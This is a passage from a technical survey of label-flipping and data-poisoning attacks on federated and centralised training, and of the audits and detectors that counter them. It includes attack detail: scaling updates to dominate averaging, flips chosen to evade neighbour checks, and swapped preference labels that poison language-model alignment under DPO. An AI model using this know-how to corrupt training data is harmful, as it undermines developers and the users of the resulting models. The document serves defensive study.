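$$\theta_{r+1} = \theta_r + \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} w_k\Delta_k + w_m\,\gamma\,\Delta_m,$$

where $w_m$ is the malicious client's weight in the average and $\Delta_m$ its unscaled update. Relabelling alone corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. An average has no limit on how much one term can contribute, so a large enough $\gamma$ overcomes a small weight. Kirilenko and colleagues use a factor of 10 in one of their test attacks. For a client with a fifth of the weight, that would move the model twice as far as its unscaled update would if it were the only client in the round.

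Client sampling is much less of an obstacle for an attacker who scales up their update. A client that only relabels its data usually has to take part repeatedly, because honest clients' updates keep correcting the error. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their backdoor with a single scaled update.

Tampering with the update directly also gives an attacker more updates to choose from. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that a client that poisons only its data can send only updates that some data could produce. Their example is the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of training data can turn that gradient into 50, but a client that writes its own update can send any number. Such a client also sees the current global model each time the server selects it, so it can adapt its attack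 during training, unlike someone who relabels data once beforehand. Xie and colleagues note that attacks that alter both data and updates can be stealthier and last longer.

An attacker who controls a device's data can change its labels, but altering updates requires breaking into the training software and keeping that access. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that training on more mislabelled data produces a larger update, so a client can gain some influence without touching the software. A server that caps the size of each update removes much of the advantage of scaling up updates, though the false labels still have their ordinary effect.

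### How many malicious clients are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. Studies of attacks commonly assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and studies of defences up to 50%. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. They estimate that buying devices would cost an attacker about $25 each, or more than $6 billion in total. An attacker who had already infected that many phones could make money more directly, such as by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control that many clients, but would probably control the server as well.

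They propose much lower limits for federations of consumer devices: 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who alter updates. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew about real deployments but also had an interest in the conclusion.

At these fractions, the attacks did limited damage even under plain averaging. Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, although each malicious client could train on 50,000 mislabelled images and the average honest client had 50. On Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. Altered updates from 0.01% of clients did more harm, lowering accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase.

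For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from altered updates, but its results section gives about 5 and 2. The CIFAR-10 experiments had 1,000 clients by default, so the 0.01% result, which would mean a tenth of a client, must rest on some approximation.

The effect is small mainly because of client sampling. In the FEMNIST experiments, the server drew 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.1% of the clients are malicious, about 5% of rounds, or roughly 24, include one. Honest clients can undo the damage in the other rounds, much as they did after early poisoning in the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues.

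This argument is weaker for label swaps because the experiments tested only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on every class. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that untargeted attacks are harder, and that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences. The experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which would fall by just 1.5 points if a targeted attack lowered recall on one of CIFAR-10's ten classes by 15 points.

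A small fraction of clients may also hold a large fraction of a rare class. If 0.1% of a million phones are malicious, the attacker controls 1,000 phones. If only 500 honest phones have source-class examples, and all 1,500 phones have the same number of them, two thirds of the source class carries the false label. For a class that every phone has, the relabelled share would be about 0.1%, and the swap would almost certainly fail. The limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose are therefore reassuring for common classes but much less so for rare ones.

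They also assume that the service can stop attackers from registering large numbers of fake clients. If it can't, the cost of buying phones is no longer a useful guide, and the sybil attack that Fung and colleagues studied becomes feasible.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely in federations of businesses, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. They tested data poisoning by assuming that a small fraction of the companies' customers submit false data, either spread across the companies or concentrated in a few, and found no effect. Their test does not cover an employee who relabels a company's own records. In a federation of eight banks, one such employee can corrupt an eighth of the clients, and more than an eighth of the source class if that bank records most of the account takeovers.

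Recent experiments still use high fractions of malicious clients. In their 2026 tests, Kirilenko and colleagues made 20% of 20 clients malicious from the first round, and Perifanis and Pavlidis varied the share from 10% to 100% of ten clients. With so few clients, these percentages can mean only a few malicious participants, which is plausible for a group of hospitals or banks, but they would be a poor model of an app with a billion users.

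Tolpegin and colleagues mention one real case of poisoning, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive and racist language from Twitter users. The case is evidence that outsiders will corrupt a system's training data if they can. But it involved neither federated training nor a label swap, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of clients an attacker could control.

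## Checking labels and models in centralised training

An organisation that holds all its training data can start by checking who set each label, how many examples each class has, and whether a second person would choose the same label. These checks take the least work and can also help identify who swapped the labels. Software that searches for wrong labels takes more work and identifies only suspicious examples.

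### Annotators, class counts and second opinions

A provenance check compares the labels supplied by different people or companies. Suppose a bank has a million payments, 1,000 of which are account takeovers, and divides them at random among ten annotators. Each should find about 100 takeovers, with a standard deviation of about 10. An annotator who labels half of their takeovers "legitimate" will report about 50, too few to be chance. One who mislabels a fifth will report about 80, which is harder to detect because at least one of ten honest annotators would report a count that low about 20% of the time.

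The comparison between annotators is fair only if the bank assigns payments at random, because an honest annotator who handles a region with little fraud will also report few takeovers. The bank should also save a copy of the annotators' original labels, because comparing it with the current labels exposes an insider's later edits.

Class counts can help reveal relabelling if the auditor measures each change as a percentage of that class. When someone relabels 200 of the 1,000 takeovers as legitimate, the takeover class shrinks by 20%, while the legitimate class grows by only 0.02%. A real fall in fraud would look the same, so the bank needs an independent figure for comparison, such as the number of refunds it paid to victims. Class counts can't reveal a swap that relabels equal numbers in each direction, because both totals stay the same.

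To check for swapped labels, a second annotator labels some of the same examples without seeing the first labels. In a table of first labels against second labels, a swap puts many of the disagreements in one cell. If a model produced the first labels, the second labels have to come from a different source, because running the same model again would repeat its errors.

Labelling every example three times and taking the majority label also weakens the attack, but it triples the labelling work. If an attacker controls a fraction $q$ of the annotators, and honest annotators make no mistakes, the false label wins on a fraction $3q^2 - 2q^3$ of source-class examples. An attacker who controls 10% of the annotators then relabels 2.8% of these examples instead of 10%, and one who controls 20% relabels 10.4%.

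### Comparing each label with its neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a method that automatically corrects labels before training. For each training example, it finds the $k$ most similar other examples and the most common label among these neighbours. If the fraction of neighbours with that label is at least $\eta$, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example is given that label. For example, a relabelled airplane gets its original label back if enough of its neighbours are correctly labelled airplanes.

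They tested the method on breast-cancer records, spam emails and handwritten digits (1s against 7s), with 100 training examples in each run. When an attacker flipped the 20% of labels that did the most damage, a linear classifier's error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on the emails and 6.0 on the digits. Relabelling brought the error close to its original level on all three. On clean data, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, because some correctly labelled examples lie among neighbours of the other class.

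These were small two-class problems, and the attacker wanted errors of any kind. Paudice and colleagues also used a trusted validation set to choose $k$. With two classes and $\eta = 0.5$, the setting in the main experiment, the most common label always meets the threshold, so the method replaces every label with its neighbours' majority. That would be risky for a rare class. If only four takeovers resemble a given one and $k$ is 11, at least seven of its neighbours will be legitimate payments, and the method will relabel a correctly labelled takeover as legitimate. A bank would do better to have a person review the suspicious labels than to let the software change them.

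The result also depends on how the software measures similarity. For images, auditors usually compare features from a neural network, and Dey and Islam showed that the choice of network matters more than the choice of test. They examined the dog → cat version of FLIP, the label-only trigger attack, which relabels 28% of the dogs. They scored each image by the fraction of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. The AUROC, which is the chance that a changed label scores higher than an unchanged one, was as follows:

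| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the altered labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels | 0.967 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on the altered labels had moved the mislabelled dogs towards the cats in feature space, so the features no longer distinguished them. An auditor should therefore avoid features from a model that has already trained on the suspect labels. The last row is a control, since an auditor would not have the correct labels.

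A good AUROC does not guarantee a good model after cleaning. Dey and Islam also compared each image with the average features of every class. The AUROC of this method was 0.951, slightly lower than that of the neighbour check, but when they deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained, the attack success rate was 25.7%, compared with 53.6% for the neighbour check. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, including images that are never deleted. For a plain label swap, the equivalent test would be to retrain on the cleaned data and measure source-class recall.

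The ranking reversed when the attacker knew about the audit and chose flips to avoid it. The class-average check found 1.4% of the flips designed to pass it, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of them. Only 265 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 dogs (5%) resembled cats closely enough to pass the neighbour check if relabelled individually, too few for a swap that has to outnumber the correct labels. This count assumes that the neighbours keep their correct labels, so an attacker who relabels a whole cluster of similar dogs could hide many more.

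### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced in *Confident Learning*, estimates how many examples have each combination of given label and true label. It needs no trusted labels and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and predict the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
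2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
3. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of examples labelled $i$ whose predicted probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$. An example that passes several thresholds counts only under its most probable class.
4. Scale each row of counts to match the number of examples with that label, and divide by the size of the dataset.

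In symbols, with $n_i$ now meaning the number of training examples labelled $i$ and $n$ the total,

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labelled}\ j} \hat p(j \mid x), \qquad \hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

Take 1,000 airplanes, 1,000 birds and 1,000 trucks, and suppose an attacker labels 200 of the airplanes "bird". An ideal model then gives every airplane a probability of 0.8 for "airplane" and 0.2 for "bird", and is certain about real birds and trucks. The airplane threshold is 0.8. The bird threshold is the average over 1,000 real birds and 200 airplanes, or

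$$t_{\text{bird}} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 1 + 200 \times 0.2}{1{,}200} \approx 0.87.$$

Each relabelled airplane passes the airplane threshold and fails the bird threshold, so it counts as an airplane with the label "bird". The estimated numbers are:

| Given label | True airplane | True bird | True truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

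The 200 in the "bird" row is the number of swapped examples. Dividing 200 by the column total of 1,000 gives the relabelled share, 20%. Real predictions vary around the average, so many examples fall below every threshold. If only half of each group passed a threshold, the "bird" row would contain 100 and 500, and step 4 would scale these back up to 200 and 1,000.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed label errors. When 20% of labels were wrong and 60% of the possible kinds of error never occurred, it found 88% of the wrong labels, and 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy from 78.2% to 91.3%. A label swap from one class to another in a ten-class dataset is a more extreme case, because 89 of the 90 possible kinds of error never occur.

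A large off-diagonal cell is not enough evidence of sabotage. In ImageNet, a large public image collection, the largest cell contained 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". Another 433 were labelled "missile" and assigned to "projectile". The next largest cell was "tub" and "bathtub", and one class, "maillot", appeared twice. People who checked 500 flagged images found a problem in 58%, such as several objects in one image or overlapping classes. An auditor should look at the images in a large cell and then find out who labelled them.

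### When the false label is in the majority

Both methods rely on correct labels elsewhere in the data. Nearest-neighbour relabelling reduces the share of false labels only if that share starts below one half, and increases it if it starts above. By the earlier binomial calculation, with 11 neighbours, a low threshold and randomly chosen false labels, relabelling would reduce a share of 40% to 25% but increase one of 60% to 75%.

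Confident learning can in principle go further against one-way relabelling. If 600 of the 1,000 airplanes are labelled "bird", an ideal model gives each airplane a probability of 0.4 for "airplane" and 0.6 for "bird". The thresholds become 0.4 for "airplane" and 0.85 for "bird", so the relabelled airplanes still pass only the airplane threshold. Real birds raise the bird threshold above 0.6 because they have an even higher probability of being labelled "bird". This example agrees with a result that Northcutt and colleagues proved for cases where each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

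That result depends on accurate probabilities. A network that memorises tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so at a share of 60% it would probably miss many false labels and flag many correct ones. When Northcutt and colleagues made 70% of all CIFAR-10 labels wrong, cleaning the data raised test accuracy only from 26.8% to 34.5% in the setting with the most uneven errors. Those errors affected many pairs of classes at once, so a single swap might be easier to find.

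A two-way swap has a strict limit. Suppose an attacker labels 80% of the airplanes "bird" and 80% of the birds "airplane". Someone who exchanged the names of the two classes and then made mistakes on 20% of the labels would produce the same dataset. No calculation on the images and labels can distinguish these two histories. Confident learning would flag the remaining correct labels as errors, and cleaning would complete the swap. If the swap is already complete, every label agrees with its neighbours and nothing looks wrong. (A complete one-way swap is easier to notice because the source class disappears.)

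The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset. DINOv2 features can show that two groups of images differ, but not which group should be called "bird". CLIP connects images with words, so it could provide a first warning. Verified examples are more reliable, and a few are enough if the relabelled share is large.

If the auditor draws $n$ source-class examples at random and checks their recorded labels, the chance of finding at least one false label is $1-(1-r)^n$, where $r$ is the relabelled share. But a single false label might be an ordinary mistake. The last column of the table assumes that ordinary mistakes give the target label to 1% of source-class examples. It shows how many examples the auditor needs for a 95% chance of detecting the swap and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm on one pair of classes chosen in advance.

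| Relabelled share | For a 95% chance of one false label | To rule out ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 181 |

An auditor who does not know which classes to suspect can detect a complete swap with two verified examples per class, or 20 examples for ten classes. If labelling mistakes are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance that both examples from at least one of the ten classes have the same wrong label by mistake is at most 0.1%.

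The auditor has to choose examples by their true class, not by the label on file. The bank can start with customers who have proved that someone took over their accounts, then look up the payments from those takeovers in the training data. Checking payments labelled "legitimate" at random would be much slower. If 200 of about 999,000 are really from takeovers, the bank would have to check about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

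### Auditing a finished model

A buyer who receives only a trained model has no labels to inspect, but the confusion-matrix test is enough to detect a plain label swap. It works even if the buyer can only send inputs and read predictions. Errors on inputs that the buyer would not think to test are harder to find. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which one class also accepts a foreign category. In one example, a CIFAR-10 model classifies pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. CIFAR-10 has no class for such pictures, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the error.

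In one procedure, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model on data and settings that the authority specifies. The authority also trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones, using different random seeds. It measures the distance between the raw outputs of the company's model and those of each clean model on a set of test images, and takes the median distance as the company's model's score. If the score exceeds the threshold that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored models, the authority concludes that the company's model has a backdoor.

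Berta and colleagues measured success with Youden's $J$, the fraction of backdoored models detected plus the fraction of clean models passed, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. With ordinary training, the method scored 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It scored 1.00 on both when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to provoke mistakes. K-Arm, which searches for a small trigger, scored 0.36 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 0 in the other three cases. Each score comes from only 28 models, so even a perfect score is statistically consistent with a true $J$ as low as 0.80.

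The method did less well when some providers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. In a mixed test that included such models, $J$ fell to 0.39. Using generated images that resembled possible backdoor inputs raised $J$ to 0.68. But on a face-recognition task without such providers, $J$ was 0.07 with generated images and 0.71 with training images. An authority would have to find out which images work for its own task before relying on the result.

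Most purchases do not meet the audit's assumptions. The authority must supply the training data and know the whole training procedure, so it cannot test a model that a company built from private data. The audit takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse the threshold as long as the test task stays secret. A company that trained for fewer rounds than agreed could also fail the test without having planted a backdoor. Berta and colleagues did not test label swaps, which a confusion matrix can check for with far less computation.

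### Swapped preference labels in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these marks to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to favour the chosen answers without a reward model. As in a label swap, exchanging the two marks leaves the text unchanged. Counting labels cannot reveal the exchange, because every comparison still has one chosen and one rejected answer.

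*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious annotator who can change the preference labels but not the answers. In the paper's experiments, an existing attack flipped 5% of the labels to make three language models write longer answers. After DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 74,000 comparisons, answers were 25% to 44% longer than those of models trained on the original labels. On HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 comparisons, they were 55% to 163% longer. Removing redundant flips reduced their number by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, and the answers were still at least 27% longer.

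Unlike a classifier's prediction, the length of an answer can change by small amounts, which may be why 5% was enough here. Robustness to one kind of flip may also not carry over to another. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels manipulated models and evaded conventional defences.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of flips for DPO with a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a DPO setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data at the parameters the attacker wants. To make training stop exactly there, the flips have to cancel $g$, so

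$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

The loss is a sum over comparisons, so adding more honest comparisons of the same kind usually makes $\lVert g\rVert$ larger and the attack require more flips. Honest source-class examples have the same effect on a label swap. The bound does not show how many flips are enough, and it does not apply directly to a full language model.

Ordinary disagreement makes deliberate flips hard to find. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks from random errors by careless or inexpert annotators. Such errors may be common. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the human preferences in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. Reversing all of these before DPO gave better results than leaving them unchanged, which suggests that more of them were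 wrong than right. An attack on 5% of the comparisons could easily go unnoticed among them.

Some recent methods estimate whether each comparison is reversed. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), a comparison with an estimated flip probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and one above 0.5 can train the model to prefer the answer labelled worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that one setting corrected 27% of flipped comparisons when the better answer was hard to tell and 85% when it was clear, while discarding at most 0.05% of the correct comparisons. Another setting corrected fewer but estimated the underlying preferences equally well. These methods need most comparisons of a given kind to be correct, or they will reverse the honest ones.

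A second opinion may be more informative if the auditor checks which answers the disputed marks favoured. Suppose people judge 1,000 comparisons again and, for ordinary reasons, disagree with 220 of the original marks, half of which favoured the longer answer. If an attack flipped another 50 marks towards longer answers, the split would become 160 to 110, about three standard deviations from even, while the total rate of disagreement would rise only from 22% to 27%. Honest annotators may favour longer answers too, so the auditor should compare the split across annotators before suspecting anyone.

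## Finding the clients that relabel their data

A federated server never sees its clients' labels, so it has to judge clients by the updates they send or the accuracy they report. False labels leave a clear trace in the parameters of the model's last layer, which are a small part of each update, and most detectors examine those parameters. These detectors tend to work when honest clients hold similar data, but when the data differ, an honest client with unusual data can leave much the same trace as a malicious one.

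### The trace in the output layer

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ a score $o_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{o_i}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$. For an example with label $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log\sum_j e^{o_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to any one score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

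where $y_i$ is now 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. Suppose the model gives a picture of an airplane a probability of 0.90 for "airplane", the source class, and 0.05 for "bird", the target class. The gradient then depends on the label:

| Label on the picture | Gradient at "airplane" | Gradient at "bird" | Other eight classes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (honest) | 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 | 0.05 − 0 = +0.05 | +0.05 |
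| Bird (relabelled) | 0.90 − 0 = +0.90 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 | +0.05 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. As described earlier, the false label lowers the airplane score much more than the correct label raises it. The false label also raises the bird score, while the other eight scores have the same gradient with either label.

Each score comes from a row of weights in the last layer, $o_i = w_i\cdot a + b_i$, where $a$ is the list of features the earlier layers extract from the picture. The gradient for $w_i$ is therefore $(p_i-y_i)\,a$. Relabeling one airplane as a bird adds $a$ to the gradient for the airplane row, subtracts $a$ from the gradient for the bird row and leaves the other rows' gradients unchanged, however confident the model is. An update sums many such steps, so the conflict between honest and malicious clients accumulates in those two rows.

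The two rows are easy to miss in the whole update. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, two rows of the last layer contain only about 1,000 of the roughly 11 million parameters. The earlier layers receive a mixture of the errors from all ten scores, and many of their features are used for every class. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues measured this by having one client train on its CIFAR-10 images twice, first with the correct labels and then with its cats labelled as dogs.

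| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, relabelled | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Source and target rows | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| Other rows of the output layer | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

An angle above 90° means the two versions pull the parameters in opposing directions. The first line of the table probably exaggerates the dilution. The lengths are changes in the parameters divided by the learning rate of 0.01, so 351,123 would mean a typical parameter moved by about 1 in a single round, which is implausibly far for ordinary weights. ResNet18 also stores running averages of its internal signals, which could outweigh everything else in both updates if the comparison included them.

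A client that relabels only a fraction $q$ of its airplanes leaves a trace $q$ times as strong as one that relabels them all. At $q = 10\%$, the average gradient at "airplane" is 0 instead of −0.10, a difference that random variation between batches can easily hide. But the attacker also loses influence, because ten such clients contribute only as many false labels as one client of the same size that relabels every airplane.

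Honest clients can produce gradients with the same signs as malicious ones. A client with many pictures of birds and none of airplanes pushes the bird score up and the airplane score down, though usually less strongly than a malicious client and on pictures with different features. In one experiment, Jebreel and colleagues gave each client images of a single digit and had four clients relabel their 7s as 1s. The malicious updates were very close to those of honest clients that held 1s.

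### Comparing clients with one another

The detector that Tolpegin and colleagues proposed looks only at the weights for the suspected source class:

1. In each round, subtract the global model's parameters from each client's, and keep only the weights for that class.
2. Pool the results over many rounds and rescale every weight to have the same mean and spread.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the updates differ most, and plot each update along the top two.

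Malicious updates should then form their own cluster. If the server doesn't know the source class, it repeats the procedure for every class.

The clusters were visibly separate on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST when 2% to 20% of the clients were malicious. At 2%, one of the 50 clients was malicious and would have supplied about 19 of the 950 updates in a typical plot. Pooling updates from many rounds makes such a small group easier to see. But a person has to interpret the plot, and Tolpegin and colleagues give no detection rate or rule for deciding which cluster is malicious. They tested only on IID data and left partial relabelling to future work.

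FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed against sybils, looks for clients that are too similar. Sybils share one goal, so their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with different data. The server keeps a running total $h_i$ of each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity of every pair,

$$\cos(h_i,h_j) = \frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},$$

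which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It then reduces the learning rate of clients that closely resemble another client. Cosine similarity ignores length, so sybils cannot escape by making some of their updates longer than others. History matters because two updates from a single round may look alike or different by chance.

FoolsGold works without an estimate of how many clients are malicious and can in principle cope with sybils that outnumber honest clients, but it needs at least one honest client with examples of each class. A lone malicious client may escape the penalty because no other client resembles it. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the computation also grows quickly, since the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of clients. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 clients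 form about 50 million. The server also has to store every client's history.

FoolsGold's main weakness is that honest clients may also resemble one another. Fung and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which each honest client holds a different digit, which suits FoolsGold well. When Jebreel and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 100 clients, the honest updates were so similar that FoolsGold penalised them and let some malicious ones through, and the attack success rate came close to 100%. Plain FedAvg did much better. FoolsGold generally worked on evenly divided CIFAR-10, whose images vary more. It did much worse when the clients' CIFAR-10 data were uneven, because the honest updates then differed so much that the conflict over two classes no longer stood out.

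Jebreel and colleagues look for that conflict more directly. Their method, which they later published under the name LFighter, works as follows when the clients' data are IID or only moderately uneven:

1. For each class, add up the lengths of all the clients' gradients in that class's row of the output layer. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target.
2. Keep only those two rows from each client and split the clients into two clusters with k-means, which groups points around two averages.
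3. In each cluster, find the largest angle between each client and any other member, and average these angles. Multiply the average by the cluster's share of the clients.
4. Exclude the cluster with the lower score and average the remaining updates with FedAvg.

Small or tightly packed clusters get low scores. If six malicious clients had an average largest angle of 40° and 14 honest ones had 80°, the scores would be 0.3 × 40 = 12 and 0.7 × 80 = 56. With ten clients in each group, the scores would be 20 and 40, so the method can still pick the right cluster when half the clients are malicious, as long as the malicious updates are more alike than the honest ones.

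The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to half the clients malicious. The method was the most reliable of those compared, and on evenly divided CIFAR-10 it excluded every attacker and no honest client. It also kept source-class accuracy steady during training. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and half the clients malicious, the standard deviation of that accuracy was 17% of its mean, compared with 38% under FedAvg and 40% under FoolsGold. Without an attack, it was 14% under FedAvg.

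However, the procedure always excludes one of the two clusters, so it removes honest clients in every round if there is no attack. This did little harm in the experiments, probably because the remaining clients had similar data. It could do more harm if the excluded cluster consisted of the only two hospitals that treat a rare disease.

A different version handles clients that each hold a single class. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. If two clusters have their largest gradient at the same class, the server excludes the smaller one, assuming that honest holders of the target class outnumber the attackers. It also excludes any client that fits no cluster. This version excluded no honest clients on MNIST, where ten clients held each digit. But it would exclude an honest client as an outlier if no other client held its class, which is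 true of every honest client in the example from Fung and colleagues.

### Comparing clients with a baseline

*GShield*, from December 2025, learns what honest updates look like during several "safe rounds", in which it assumes that no client is malicious. In each of these rounds, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. It then averages the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that cluster's similarity scores over the safe rounds. Later, it keeps a client whose score is $\text{sim}_i$ only if

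$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a chosen cut-off. If honest scores followed a normal distribution exactly, a cut-off of 1.96 would still exclude 5% of honest updates.

The experiments had 50 clients with uneven data, half of which took part in each round. With 5 safe rounds and 25% of the clients malicious, source-class recall on EMNIST digits was 97.9% with the paper's defence and 85% to 87% with four other defences. On one of two network-intrusion datasets, it was 76.8% with the paper's defence and below 1% with every other defence. The paper's table and text give different datasets for this result.

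Other results are weaker. With 15 safe rounds on Fashion-MNIST, *GShield* beat FLAME, which clusters updates and adds noise to the model, by only 0.3 points. On EMNIST, extending the safe phase from 5 to 15 rounds lowered *GShield*'s recall from 97.9% to 88.4%, although a longer attack-free period should have helped. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs or how often *GShield* wrongly excluded honest clients.

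The safe phase is also hard to guarantee, because a client that relabels its data from the first round may become part of the baseline. The baseline stays fixed after the safe rounds, while honest updates change as the model converges. *FedNIA* avoids a safe phase by feeding random noise to each client's model and looking for unusual activity in its layers, but it assumes that most clients in a round are honest.

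Another approach compares each client with the others in the same round. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, give the server 1,000 labelled images. For each client, the server applies the update to the global model and measures the change in accuracy, $g_i$. It then computes

$$z_i = \frac{g_i - \text{median}(g)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. The server rejects an update if $z_i$ is below −3.5. It also rejects updates that are unusually long or point away from the round's median update. The cut-off is relative because an honest client with unusual data may lower accuracy when its update is applied alone, yet still help once the server averages it with others. The accepted updates then count in proportion to a trust score that reflects each client's record.

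One test used MNIST with 50 clients, ten per round, of which 20% were malicious. With moderately uneven data, the server rejected 95.8% of malicious updates and 9.7% of honest ones. With very uneven data, it rejected 88.6% of malicious updates and 23.1% of honest ones.

These attackers used a cyclic shift, which gives every example a false label and is much easier to detect from overall accuracy than a label swap. If the median change were zero and the scale 0.3 points, the server would reject an update that lowered accuracy by more than 1.05 points, or about 11 of the 1,000 images. A client that relabelled one class could cause up to ten extra errors among the roughly 100 source-class images and still pass this check. Measuring the change separately for each class would make the check more sensitive, although with only about 100 images per class, the results would vary more by chance.

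### When the server cannot see individual updates

All of these detectors inspect each client's update. This conflicts with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the combined update but none of the individual ones. Federations use this protocol because an individual update can leak information about the client's data. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the server does not use secure aggregation. An operator who wants to detect relabelling from individual updates must therefore give up some of the clients' privacy.

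*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) avoids the conflict by testing the combined model. After each round, the server sends the new model to a random set of clients. Each client counts the model's errors on its own data, class by class, and compares the counts with those of recent models. If the errors for some class have changed more than usual, the client votes to reject the model. If enough clients do, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model.

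On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the method detected up to 100% of the semantic backdoor attacks of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases. None of the validating clients had any examples of the backdoor, so they could only have noticed its side effects on other images. A label swap should be easier to detect, because any validator with source-class examples can measure the error directly. This is an inference, since the experiments did not include label swaps. If the source class is rare, most validators would have too few examples to detect the swap.

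Malicious validators can vote to accept a poisoned model or reject a clean one, so the method needs an honest majority in each round. It also relies on the poisoned model differing visibly from earlier ones. A one-off attack can produce such a change, but clients that relabel their data from the start may raise the error rate gradually. Andreina and colleagues argue that early backdoors fade quickly, but this is less reassuring if the same clients keep sending poisoned updates.

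The method does not identify the malicious client, and it discards the work of every honest client in the same round. In the setup that Tolpegin and colleagues used, with five malicious clients among 50, a detector that caught them every time would discard 42% of the rounds.

### Accuracy reports from clients

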